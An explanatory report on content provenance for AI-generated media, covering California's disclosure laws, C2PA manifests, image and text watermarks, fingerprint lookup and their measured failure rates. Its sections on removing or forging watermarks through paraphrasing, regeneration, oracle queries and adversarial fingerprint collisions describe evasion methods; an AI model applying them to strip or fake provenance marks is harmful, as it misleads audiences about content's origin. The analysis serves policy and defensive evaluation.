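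If California's duties were all in force when the flood happened, the resident's new phone would record its model and the time by default. The newspaper could still lose this data, because the law doesn't cover news websites. Seven of the eight websites where Metawatch found manifests belong to news outlets, so the law would do little for pictures like those. If the newspaper did keep the data, the social platform would have to show it and not knowingly strip it. The stranger's screenshot would then remove it without breaking the platform rules. The AI tool that raised the water in the picture would have to add its own disclosure, so viewers could learn that AI had altered the picture, but not that it came from the resident's phone.

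### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

SB 1000 requires the provider's hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Although a C2PA manifest reveals tampering, it can hardly meet this standard on its own because anyone can remove it with a screenshot. A provider would probably have to add a watermark, and even good watermarks have limits.

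The legislature has always qualified the requirement that disclosures be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* quotes the 2024 wording, which applied that standard to visible labels only "to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 1000 deleted the duty to offer visible labels and put the qualification at the head of the section on hidden ones, so it now covers the whole duty: the disclosure's content, its durability, and its compatibility with the checking tool and industry standards. The earlier law required the details in a hidden disclosure only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". Without "reasonable", a provider may find it harder to argue that a feasible disclosure would cost too much.

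The new sentence can be read in two ways. The first is that a provider must make the disclosure as durable as current technology allows. The second is that a provider has no duty if no available mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove, because the provider then can't meet all the criteria at once. A court would probably prefer the first reading, since the second would excuse every provider and leave the law with almost no effect. The words "to the extent" also support the first reading because they suggest a matter of degree.

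On the first reading, the standard rises as watermarks improve, without a new law. But the act sets no test for what is feasible in a given year. It doesn't specify, for example, how many of the marks must survive compression or how much skill the person removing them may have. Government lawyers enforce the act through civil actions, so judges and expert witnesses may have to address these questions.

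The disclosure can give its details through a link to "a permanent internet website", which suits a watermark with room for only a short reference number. But a website lasts only as long as someone pays for it, and the section doesn't assign anyone to take it over, a role archivists call the preserver, if the provider goes out of business.

SB 1000 also exempts "minor modifications" by AI, including cropping, resizing, format conversion and changes to colour or brightness. This spares people from labels on trivial edits, but a crop isn't always trivial. If an AI tool had cropped the neighbour out of the flood photograph, the edit would not have required disclosure, even though the neighbour might later need the full picture as evidence. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy would support the bill only if legislators amended it, and asked for further work on this exemption.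 It also objected to the loss of the visible-label option, which it considers the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

### The case for the duties

The best argument for legal duties is that, without them, even companies that help to steer C2PA have removed its data. The Post found this on platforms owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that its March results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The improvement between the two audits weakens this argument somewhat, although the companies already knew that regulation was coming.

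AI companies and platforms also need to coordinate, because a company gains little by marking its output if platforms strip the mark, and a platform gains little by reading marks that few companies add. The law can require both to act and to use compatible formats. Compatibility matters because platforms have to read provenance data only if it is in a widely adopted format. The 2024 act required AI providers to follow widely accepted industry standards, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, and SB 1000 keeps a similar requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), lists no opponents of the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, supported it on condition of further changes, including an exemption for systems sold to businesses.

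### Microsoft's objection

Young and colleagues, writing for Microsoft in January 2026, object that some legislation calls for measures that "are not technically feasible", and give California's phrase as an example. Beginners can remove visible labels, and skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden ones. Young and colleagues want lawmakers to start with methods that are ready to use and raise the requirements as the technology improves.

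Microsoft makes AI systems and owns LinkedIn, so it has an interest in milder rules. But Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both the 2024 act and SB 1000, concedes much the same point in the committee's analysis, saying that some ways of marking content can't yet withstand deliberate attacks, or even file compression and conversion. SB 1000 largely meets the objection by dropping visible labels and limiting the rest of the duty to what is feasible. The public may still hear "permanent" and expect more than a provider can deliver.

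The objection is much weaker against a duty to retain data, because a platform can keep the manifest that arrives with an upload without anyone having to invent an indelible mark. This requires money and storage, but C2PA already provides for it.

Young and colleagues also object that if platforms must show any provenance data in a widely adopted format, they may end up showing ordinary Exif or IPTC metadata that someone has falsified. The September amendments don't resolve this, because the duty in AB 2713 still covers data that follows an established standard, whether or not anyone has signed it. A platform could reduce the harm by clearly separating signed details from unsigned ones, but the law doesn't require this.

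### A platform's duty and an archive's

InterPARES expects an archive to document every reproduction it makes. Compared with that, a Californian platform will have a narrow duty.

| | Archive under the InterPARES requirements | Large platform under AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| History that arrives with the item | Keep it linked to the item | Don't knowingly strip it, where feasible |
| The custodian's own copying | Record the date, the person responsible, and the effect on form and content | No duty |
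| A copy known to be unfaithful | Make sure users can easily find out | No duty |
| How long to keep the history | For as long as the archive keeps the record | No period stated |

The most serious gap is that the platform has no duty to record its own copying, because it changes nearly every file it receives. Suppose it resizes the newspaper's photograph but leaves the manifest in place. The manifest's hard binding to the file no longer matches, and the reader can't tell whether the platform or a stranger changed the picture. If the platform recorded the resizing, as an archive records a conversion, the reader could tell.

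The download option has a similar weakness. Copyright owners feared that letting users download content with its provenance data would encourage piracy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026). The final law lets a platform offer the data alone, in a form that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. But a reader who downloads the manifest and saves the resized picture separately can't match the two by hash, and has to trust the platform that they belong together.

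An archive's full duty would be too much for a platform, because keeping every detail of every upload would create a vast collection of names, devices and locations. AB 2713 therefore doesn't require platforms to maintain or display personal information, and its ban on stripping protects only signatures and data that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. The platform may therefore remove the resident's location. If the location is part of the signed manifest, though, simply deleting it would invalidate the rest. The platform would have to use C2PA's redaction procedure and sign its own manifest, which would also record that it had handled the file.

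## Can a mark inside the content survive editing and deliberate removal?

California's requirement for a disclosure that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove" pushes AI companies towards watermarks, which stay in place when a platform discards a file's metadata. Whether a watermark remains readable depends on how the file is later changed and whether someone tries to remove the mark.

### How a detector finds a hidden pattern

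To add a simple watermark to an image, software uses a secret key to compute a random-looking pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. It multiplies the pattern by a small strength, say 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and adds the result to the image. To check for the mark, a detector recomputes the pattern from the key and compares it with the image, much as a forensic examiner compares a photograph with a camera's sensor noise.

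Like the examiner, the detector first filters out most of the scene. It then multiplies what is left at each pixel by the pattern's value there, and averages the products:

score = Σ*py* / *N*

Here *p* is the pattern, *y* is the filtered brightness and *N* is the number of pixels. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a freshly marked picture the score is close to 2.

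Suppose a small picture has 10,000 pixels, and its filtered brightness has a standard deviation of 20. The score of an unmarked picture then has a standard deviation of 20 / √10,000 = 0.2. An operator who accepts one false alarm in a thousand would set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above zero, at about 0.62. If compression destroys three-quarters of the pattern, the average score of a marked picture drops from 2 to 0.5, and the detector misses the mark nearly three times in four. In a picture with a million pixels, the standard deviation would be only 0.02, and the damaged pattern would still be easy to find.

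Newer watermarks often use neural networks, or hide the pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from. Many carry a message, and the detector counts how many of its bits are correct. One of the watermarks tested in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) has 256 bits, and the detector reports a match if at least 147 are correct. An unmarked picture matches 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so it has about a 1% chance of matching at least 147.

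That rate is fine for comparing methods in a laboratory, but a platform that checked a million unmarked pictures a day would mislabel about 10,000 of them. Requiring 167 correct bits would cut the chance of mislabeling an unmarked picture to less than one in a million, but the detector would then miss a degraded mark that still matched in 155 bits.

The calculation also assumes that the detector checks for one known message. The detectors that come with TrustMark, an open-source watermark, instead report any valid message they can reconstruct. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of images, audio and video, found that these detectors reported a message in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. Checking for one known message produced no false matches in 85 unmarked images. That sample is too small to show that the false-match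 rate is tiny, since the result is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.2%.

### Capacity, visibility and robustness

A longer message leaves fewer pixels for each bit, so the detector makes more errors. In the 10,000-pixel example, a 100-bit message leaves 100 pixels for each bit. The noise in each bit's score then has a standard deviation of 20 / √100 = 2, as large as the signal, and the detector misreads about 16 of the 100 bits. The designer can reduce the errors by shortening the message or by making the pattern stronger, which eventually makes it visible. Error-correcting codes also help, but they use up some of the bits.

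Lee and Cho measured part of this trade-off by strengthening two watermarks in steps and then editing the pictures with three AI editors. Every increase made marked pictures easier to tell from unmarked ones after editing, but reduced fidelity to the source picture. The limit on message length is also why many image watermarks hold only a reference number, which can be used to find a fuller history stored elsewhere.

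### Why text is harder

Text is harder to mark invisibly than an image, because readers see every letter but don't notice a pixel that is two levels brighter. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that swapping synonyms to mark finished text slightly changes its meaning. Newer methods therefore add the mark while the model generates the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each possible next token a random-looking number *R* between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the highest value of *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Averaged over all keys, each token appears exactly as often as it would have without the mark, but the chosen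 tokens tend to have high values of *R*. A detector with the key recomputes these values and adds up −ln(1 − *R*) over the whole text.

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so 100 tokens score about 100. A threshold of about 134 gives one false alarm in a thousand unmarked texts. If the model had three equally likely options at every step, marked text would average 1.83 per token and score about 183. If only one token in ten offered that choice and the rest were forced, the score would be about 108, well within the range of unmarked text.

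Forced tokens, where only one choice is correct, are common in factual writing and computer code, and they can't carry a mark. Android Authority relays an example from Anthropic in which the only accurate next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" is "Mathematica". When someone asks Claude to proofread text they wrote, only Claude's corrections can carry a mark.

Sander, Chang and colleagues tested their watermark on answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, averaging about 150 tokens each. The detector identified 63.3% of the answers at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so a hit has a likelihood ratio of 633 (63.3 / 0.1). If other evidence suggests a 10% chance that the marked model wrote a text, a hit raises that to about 99%, while a miss lowers it only to 4%. The false alarm rate is unusually well supported, because the researchers checked it on a million Wikipedia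 passages. But this was a laboratory test of a new watermark, so it doesn't show how well the watermark survives when people copy and rewrite the text.

Rewriting is especially damaging because each token's number depends on the tokens before it. *Watermarking* (2026), a study of how to audit these systems, gives the share of evidence that survives as (1 − δ)^(*h*+1), where δ is the share of tokens replaced and *h* is the number of earlier tokens the method uses. If *h* is 3 and an editor replaces 15% of the tokens, 0.85⁴, or about 52%, of the evidence survives.

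A full paraphrase does much more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing erased the mark from 58 of 59 texts in which a detector had found Google's SynthID text watermark. The detector had recognised only about 20% of the marked texts before paraphrasing, and it flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that had never been marked. These results come from a research version of SynthID, and Google's own detector may do better. Still, a student who rewords a chatbot's essay to sound more natural could remove the mark without knowing it was there.

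### Compression, cropping and resizing

Most damage to watermarks comes from edits that aren't meant to hide anything. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person who edits a picture for its own sake, one who suspects that editing might weaken a mark, and an attacker who tunes the changes against the detector. A survival rate measured on the first person's edits is weak evidence that a mark would survive the attacker's.

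Compression weakens a pattern gradually, as in the worked example. Cropping and resizing shift the mark out of line with the detector's pattern, a problem examiners also have with sensor noise. Even a slight misalignment makes the products cancel, and the score falls to zero although most of the mark is still there. Designers train detectors on cropped and resized pictures, or have them search for the right alignment.

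A mark inside the content can survive heavy cropping. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and Inria cropped generated images to a tenth of their content and still traced more than 90% of them, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. If the newspaper's editor cropped a marked version of the flood photograph, a watermark this robust would probably survive, but a hard binding would not.

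OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in the spring of 2026. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran 200 AI images from X through OpenAI's checker. X had removed the C2PA data from all of them, but the checker found SynthID in 36. It found none in 200 ordinary photographs, which puts the false alarm rate below about 1.8%.

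The first image with a readable watermark was posted on 25 April. Of the 55 images posted from that day on, 36 (65%) had a readable mark. The 18% figure for all the images understates survival because most of them were older than the watermark. Even 65% may be too low, since some of the 55 could have been made before the watermark was introduced or during a partial rollout.

### Editing with AI

An AI editor can rebuild the entire picture even when the user asks for a small change. Many of these editors use diffusion, which Qi and colleagues describe in two stages. The editor first mixes the picture *x*₀ with random noise ε:

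*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · ε

If *a* is 0.25, the picture and its watermark keep half their strength, and the noise has a weight of 0.87. The editor then removes the noise step by step, guided by what pictures usually look like. It can restore a doorstep or a windowsill this way, but it treats a faint artificial pattern as more noise. Qi and colleagues argue that at high noise levels no detector could recover the watermark's message, and that even a local edit can damage a watermark across the whole picture.

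According to the study, all its tables contain hypothetical values, chosen to match trends in earlier research. Its survival figures are therefore not measurements, and the study is an argument about why marks would be expected to fail.

Lee and Cho did measure survival, and most of their results are much better. They applied eight watermarks to generated images, then used five AI editors to make changes such as swapping an object or the background. They then applied seven distortions one at a time, including JPEG compression and blur but not cropping or resizing. The false alarm rate was about 1%. The table gives the percentage of marks detected, as a range across the editors.

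| Watermark | After an AI edit | After an AI edit and one further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63.2–80.4 | 35.6–47.1 |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100 | 81.8–90.8 |
| PRC | 99.4–100 | 80.0–92.8 |
| HSTR | 100 | 93.4–96.5 |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100 | 99.1–99.9 |

Repeated edits widened the differences between watermarks. After five edits in a row, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five of the other watermarks were still detected 100% of the time. Some of those five were weakening too, since a mark can weaken before its detection rate drops. In the six watermarks for which the researchers could measure this weakening well, the first edit removed between 30% and 44% of the gap between marked and unmarked scores.

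The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Qi and colleagues focus mainly on faint patterns that software adds to a finished picture, whereas Lee and Cho chose watermarks based on an image generator's starting noise, which shapes the whole picture. An AI company can build in that kind of mark as it generates an image. A phone photographing a real street has no generator, so a mark on the resident's picture would more likely be a faint added pattern. AI editing may therefore damage watermarks in genuine photographs more than those in synthetic images.

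### The impossibility argument

Someone who sets out to remove a mark can try again until it is gone. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2023), argues that under two assumptions no watermark can withstand this:

- The attacker can judge quality, meaning whether a changed text or picture is still a good response to the original request.
- The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them in a row can lead from one good response to almost any other.

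To avoid false alarms, a detector must treat most of the possible good responses as unmarked. An attacker who keeps randomly altering a response while preserving its quality will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one, without knowing the key or how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "strong" watermarking is impossible, meaning a watermark that nobody can erase without seriously reducing quality. They also removed three published text watermarks with only minor damage to the text. They expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve.

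The argument does not rule out weaker watermarks that resist common edits or make removal slow and expensive. It also allows the attacker to end up with different content. That suits someone who wants any good essay on a subject, but someone who needs one particular picture, with the right street and faces, can accept far fewer changes. How much this protects a watermark depends on the watermark. Lee and Cho cite a 2024 proof by Zhao and colleagues that regenerating an image removes any watermark that changes the pixels by less than a certain amount.

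In 2024 the NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted a contest, Erasing the Invisible, in which teams tried to remove image watermarks while keeping the pictures intact. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. The high survival rates that Lee and Cho found in 2026 don't overturn this result. Some of the watermarks they tested are newer, but the editors in their study weren't trying to remove them.

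Deployed watermarks can be removed too. For *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, researchers neutralised the SynthID watermark in images from Google's Gemini. When asked to judge the images, Gemini still identified all of those with no watermark left as AI-generated, compared with 90% of those with only SynthID. The researchers think neutralising SynthID probably exaggerated other flaws in the images. Removal can therefore leave traces for a forensic examiner, although later methods may leave fewer.

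### Forged marks

A watermark can also fail if someone adds it to genuine content. Susser and colleagues observe that a traditional watermark indicates authenticity and should be hard to forge, while an AI watermark indicates synthetic origin and should be hard to remove. Designers who concentrate on removal may neglect forgery. If an official who wants to deny the flood could put an AI company's mark on the resident's genuine photograph, detectors that look for the mark would report the photograph as synthetic. This reversal attack would not require any change to what the picture shows.

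Robustness makes one kind of forgery easier. Suppose the resident's phone had added a watermark meaning "taken by a camera". If the stranger then edits the photo to raise the water, a robust mark survives and makes a false picture look authentic. A digital signature would correctly fail after that edit. Young and colleagues also describe "fragile" watermarks, which even mild changes invalidate, but those would fail on the platform's recompressed copy too. Lee and Cho mention another approach, SEAL, which ties the mark to what the image depicts.

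### Who may use the detector

Detecting most watermarks requires the same secret that the software used to add them, because they have no equivalent of a digital signature's public key. If a company published the secret, anyone could check pictures for the mark but could also forge it.

A company can keep the secret on its own servers and check files that people upload, but attackers can still use the results to learn whether an attempt at removal or forgery has worked. Young and colleagues call such attempts "oracle attacks" and advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a detector to the public. Limits on use also help; Ali needed about four days to check 400 images with OpenAI's tool.

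Restricting access makes readers, courts and newspapers depend on the company's answer, which is a problem if the company is a party to the dispute or closes the service. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for text, a mark with two keys. The company can publish one key for a weaker public test and keep the other for full checks, which can also expose tampering with the public signal.

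Whoever runs the detector should report more than yes or no. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends reporting the score, the threshold, the expected false alarm rate, the kind of content that rate is based on and the detector's version. The version matters because a new key or a model update can change the error rates. A court that wants to recheck a 2026 result in 2046 will need the old detector and its key, so somebody has to preserve those too.

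### SynthID and the promises of 2026

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, audio, video and text. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that the video version marks every frame, and promised to release the text version to other developers. Susser and colleagues say SynthID is embedded across Google's commercial AI products.

OpenAI adopted a competitor's watermark in 2026. Its announcement, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), and two later updates set out the steps:

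- 19 May: SynthID goes into images from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's programming interface, alongside C2PA data, and the public can try a checking tool.
- 31 July: SynthID extends to supported audio, and developers can build the checks into their own software.
- 5 October: OpenAI begins extending its provenance work to text in the EU, to comply with the AI Act.

The checker covers only OpenAI's own content, though the company says it aims to support checks across platforms. If the tool finds no signal, it doesn't report whether OpenAI's tools made the file. OpenAI describes the watermark as more durable than metadata but gives no survival rates in the announcement. In a separate statement on Europe's rules, OpenAI acknowledges that "watermarks can degrade".

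For text, OpenAI uses a different watermark called textGrain, according to Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta. In their tests, SynthID's text watermark was detectable in 89% of 200-token answers, but in only 50% when the model used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Their own method was detectable in 91% of answers without speculative decoding and 89% with it. They were testing a rival product on a model they chose, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere, but an ordinary engineering decision can evidently weaken a watermark before anyone edits the text.

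Anthropic has also begun marking text. It says that Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support the marking. Selected organisations have access to its detector, and Anthropic plans to widen that access. The EU's code of practice encourages companies to combine methods. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, summarises the code as generally requiring several layers of machine-readable marking.

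### Marks in paper

Italian papermakers began marking their sheets in the late thirteenth century by fixing a figure of bent wire to the mould. The paper dried thinner over the wire, so the figure shows against the light. Examiners use these watermarks to work out where and when a mill made the paper. A letter dated 1590 on paper from a mill that opened in 1700 must be false, but one on paper from the 1580s could still be a later forgery, because the watermark doesn't show when someone wrote on the sheet.

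William Henry Ireland took advantage of this in London in the 1790s to forge letters and legal papers attributed to Shakespeare. He wrote them on blank leaves from old books. After learning that a jug was a common Elizabethan watermark, he looked for leaves that had one. The marks were genuine and of the right period, and many people accepted the papers. In 1796 the scholar Edmond Malone exposed them by comparing their spelling, language, dates and handwriting with those of authentic documents.

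## Can a stripped history be found again?

The reference number in a watermark is useful only if someone has kept the history it refers to, usually in a manifest store. C2PA uses the term "soft binding" for a watermark or fingerprint used to look up a manifest. Unlike a hard binding, it still works on a copy whose bytes have changed.

### From a copy back to its manifest

Suppose the newspaper prepares for this when it publishes the flood photograph. Its software adds a watermark containing an identifier, computes a fingerprint of the marked picture, writes both values into the manifest, signs it and puts a copy in a store. A reader later finds the picture on a social platform with no manifest attached. In the lookup procedure published by C2PA, recovery goes like this:

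1. The reader's software decodes the watermark or computes the fingerprint of the copy.
2. It sends the value to a store, with the name of the method that produced it. It can also upload the picture and leave the computing to the store.
3. The store returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, and the software downloads them.
4. The software checks whether a manifest belongs to this picture.

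Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working service of this kind. A developer decodes the picture's TrustMark watermark, then uploads the picture, the watermark's identifier as a hint, and the name of the fingerprint method to use. Adobe's server returns a manifest identifier, which the developer uses to fetch the manifest.

Step 4 is the difficult one. The signature on the recovered manifest is still valid, because the platform never altered the stored version. But the hard binding covers the newspaper's exact bytes, so the hash check fails for both the platform's legitimate copy and the stranger's doctored one.

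C2PA suggests comparing fingerprints instead. The signed manifest can include a fingerprint of the published picture, which the reader's software compares with the fingerprint of the copy. If someone has transferred the newspaper's watermark to a picture of a football match, the fingerprints will differ. This method catches a manifest attached to the wrong picture, but it is much worse at catching a small change to the right one. To catch a small change, somebody has to compare the copy with the newspaper's version, or at least its thumbnail, by eye.

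A recovered manifest describes the history of the picture the copy was made from, but not what happened to the copy afterwards.

### How a fingerprint search goes wrong

Software can match pictures by comparing their fingerprints. To make a very simple fingerprint, it shrinks the picture to a four-by-four grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. It then counts the positions where two pictures' bits differ, a number called the Hamming distance, and reports a match if that number is at or below a threshold, here 3. The codes below are invented.

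| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's version, in the store | 1110 1100 0110 0001 | | |
| Platform's compressed copy | 1110 1100 0100 0001 | 1 | Match |
| Stranger's version with raised water | 1110 1000 0100 0001 | 2 | Match |
| A flooded street in another town | 1110 0100 0111 0011 | 3 | False match |
| A reader's tight crop of the newspaper's version | 1000 0110 1011 1000 | 9 | Missed match |

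The other town's street matches because it has bright sky and dark water in roughly the same places. The tight crop doesn't match because everything in it has moved to a different square. Lowering the threshold to 2 would remove the false match but still match the doctored picture, which differs from the platform's copy by only one bit.

False matches also become more common as the store grows. Two random 16-bit codes differ in three bits or fewer about 1.1% of the time, so a search among 1,000 unrelated pictures would return about 11 wrong ones. Longer fingerprints make such accidents much rarer, but don't remove the effect of size. If a wrong pair passes the threshold with probability *p* and the store holds *N* pictures, a search with an unregistered picture returns *Np* false matches on average. With *p* at one in ten million, the averages are:

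| Pictures in the store | False matches per search |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 1 |
| 1 billion | 100 |

The operator can tighten the threshold as the store grows, at the price of missing more genuine copies.

### The October 2026 benchmark

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* measured how often such searches succeed. The three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but did not develop any of the methods they tested. They ran 35 fingerprints and 12 watermarking methods (in 39 configurations), all openly available, on images, audio and video.

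To test the image fingerprints, they built a database of 98,985 product photographs. They altered 2,000 of these in 35 ways, including compression, cropping, rotation and added text, and searched the database with the altered copies. A search succeeded only if the right picture ranked first and passed a threshold, which they set so that a wrong pair would pass about once in ten million comparisons. The last column of the table ignores the threshold and counts every search that ranked the right picture first.

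| Fingerprint | Changed copies found (%) | Right picture ranked first after a crop to 70% of each side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD, trained to detect copies | 71.2 | 98 |
| DINOv2-S, a general image model | 61.2 | 91 |
| PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta | 49.5 | 0 |
| ISCC Image-Code, an open standard | 42.7 | 12 |

The best method, the winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest, found 75.5%. It and SSCD were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial research, so a company can't put them into a product as released. Nearly all the methods worked well after compression, resizing and colour changes, but almost all failed on screenshots. When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best fingerprint ranked the original first 18% of the time, and the best one with a commercial licence did so 4% of the time.

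Making the threshold ten times stricter lowered DINOv2-S's score from 61.2% to 57.1%. A store of ten million pictures would need an even stricter threshold to keep false matches to fewer than one in a hundred searches, and the benchmark was too small to measure performance at that threshold.

Near-copies caused more errors than the choice of method. The photographs came from a product catalogue that reuses designs, such as one piece of artwork on several phone cases. The researchers removed these variants before the main test. When they left them in and treated each as a separate item, no fingerprint found more than 24% of the changed copies at a threshold meant to allow 1% false matches. Checking that details lined up geometrically didn't help, because they also line up in near-copies.

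By contrast, a different photograph of the same product matched at most 0.7% of the time. For news pictures, this suggests that two newspapers registering their own versions of one agency photograph would cause more confusion than two neighbours photographing the same flood. An operator could group the newspapers' versions under one entry.

A watermark lookup has a different weak point, because the software must recover the identifier exactly. After one ordinary JPEG save, a low-strength PixelSeal watermark kept 98.8% of its bits, but all 256 were correct in only 32% of images. A 98.8% match is plenty for checking a picture against a manifest someone already has, but not for finding an unknown manifest. TrustMark includes error correction and recovered the whole identifier every time in the same test.

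The lookup can filter out many false readings. TrustMark's decoder found an identifier in 2.7% of searches with unmarked, unregistered pictures, but a random 61-bit number will almost never match one that a store has issued. This filter is weaker for the audio watermark AudioSeal, which has only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible numbers. Even among the benchmark's 200 registered recordings, two shared a number.

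The researchers also tried a watermark and a fingerprint on the same changed copies. The table gives the percentage of copies on which each succeeded.

| | Watermark | Fingerprint | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62 | 61 | 69 |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24 | 67 | 71 |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC Video-Code) | 92 | 62 | 92 |

For images, the second method adds only seven or eight percentage points, because both methods tend to fail on the same copies, such as large crops and screenshots. The video watermark's 92% somewhat overstates its performance, because that test only compared the mark with the identifier the researchers expected. The video fingerprints produced false matches in 3.2% to 6.8% of searches, above the intended 1%. For audio, Chromaprint recognised five-second excerpts every time, but raising the pitch by two semitones cut its success rate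 to about 1%.

If the newspaper uses both methods, it should add the watermark first and then fingerprint the version it publishes. Adding the watermark changed the ISCC code of 62% of images so much that they no longer matched their unmarked originals.

These percentages depend on the mix of changes, which the researchers weighted equally. A platform that mostly compresses and shrinks pictures would get better results. Product shots on white backgrounds also don't represent street scenes well.

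None of the fingerprints withstood a deliberate attack. The researchers made 87% of unrelated pictures the contest winner's top match for a chosen target by changing each pixel by no more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. PDQ was much harder to fool, at 6% even with changes of 16 levels. The fingerprints that find the most altered copies are the easiest to forge because they respond smoothly to small changes, which lets an attacker adjust a picture gradually towards a match.

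### What Microsoft calls high confidence

Young and colleagues at Microsoft set a much stricter standard. They imagine a company that generates a picture and signs it on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, and keeps linked databases of manifests, watermark identifiers and fingerprints. They list 60 combinations of results a checker might get, accounting for attacks and errors. In one, the attached manifest is missing, the watermark is readable and the fingerprint database is unreachable.

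| Confidence | Combinations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Low | 10 |
| Lowest | 18 |
| Nothing can be asserted | 12 |

This list comes from reasoning, not an experiment, and each combination counts once however common it is, so the list does not imply a success rate of one in three.

High-confidence validation means that the file is certainly the one the company signed and that the company's statements about it are unchanged. Twenty combinations achieve it. In 16 of them, the attached manifest passes every check, including the hash, and the other methods make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

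Both routes need a matching hash. The watermark route helps when someone has removed or replaced the manifest and left the image unchanged, but not when a platform has recompressed the image. Nearly every copy recovered in the benchmark had changed pixels, so almost none would meet Microsoft's standard, which requires the history to fit the file exactly. The 69% for images measures only how often software can find a candidate history.

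Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and clearly mark any others they show. Showing only high-confidence results would protect readers from misleading matches, but would also hide the newspaper's history from almost everyone who saw the flood photograph on a platform. A tool could avoid both problems by showing the newspaper's picture as a similar image for comparison, without presenting the copy as verified.

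In the list, a fingerprint match alone never gets a high confidence rating. Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, by accident or because an attacker arranged it, and a search can return several candidates. Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches. They are probably right about most cases, but in six of the lowest-rated combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The rating seems too harsh for those six, because a matching cryptographic hash is equally exact however the software found the manifest.

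They also object to the cost of storing large numbers of fingerprints. The benchmark's researchers estimated that computing a million image fingerprints costs between about $0.66 and $2.81, depending on the method, though they did not time searches of a very large database. Most of the expense probably comes from storing pictures for comparison and paying people to look at them.

Signing on a conventional offline device, such as a laptop, is also unreliable because the owner usually has full control over the device and can replace the program that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but often can't stop an unauthorised program from using it. A manifest with a false history would then pass both the hash and signature checks. On a company's servers, the administrators have a reason to keep the service trustworthy, and the owner of the picture can't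 interfere with it.

Young and colleagues consider phones easier to secure than laptops, because Android and iOS can report whether someone has tampered with the system. The later forgery with Google's Pixel Camera app shows that phones are still not fully secure. Young and colleagues want secure hardware inside cameras, and they acknowledge that people in dangerous places often have no connection to a secure server. The resident may not have one either, since a flood can easily knock out the mobile network.

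### The flood photograph, step by step

Suppose the resident's phone signed the picture and the newspaper registered its own version. The table shows what someone holding each version could use.

| Version | Attached manifest | Newspaper's watermark | Fingerprint search | Hash check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's original | The phone's | None | Finds nothing, as nobody has registered it | Passes |
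| Newspaper's crop | The newspaper's, with the phone's inside | Readable | Finds the newspaper's manifest | Passes for the crop |
| Platform's copy | None | Probably readable | Probably finds it | Fails |
| Stranger's screenshot | None | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| AI-altered version | Perhaps the AI tool's | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails against the newspaper's manifest |

The crop does little harm because the newspaper documents it and registers the cropped picture. If the newspaper had registered only the full picture, a fingerprint such as PDQ could have failed to match the published version to it.

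The upload removes the attached manifest and breaks the exact match. Soft bindings survive compression and resizing better than other changes, so a search will probably lead to the newspaper's manifest, and through it to the phone's. The reader then has a signed history and a strong resemblance, but no proof that the bytes are the same.

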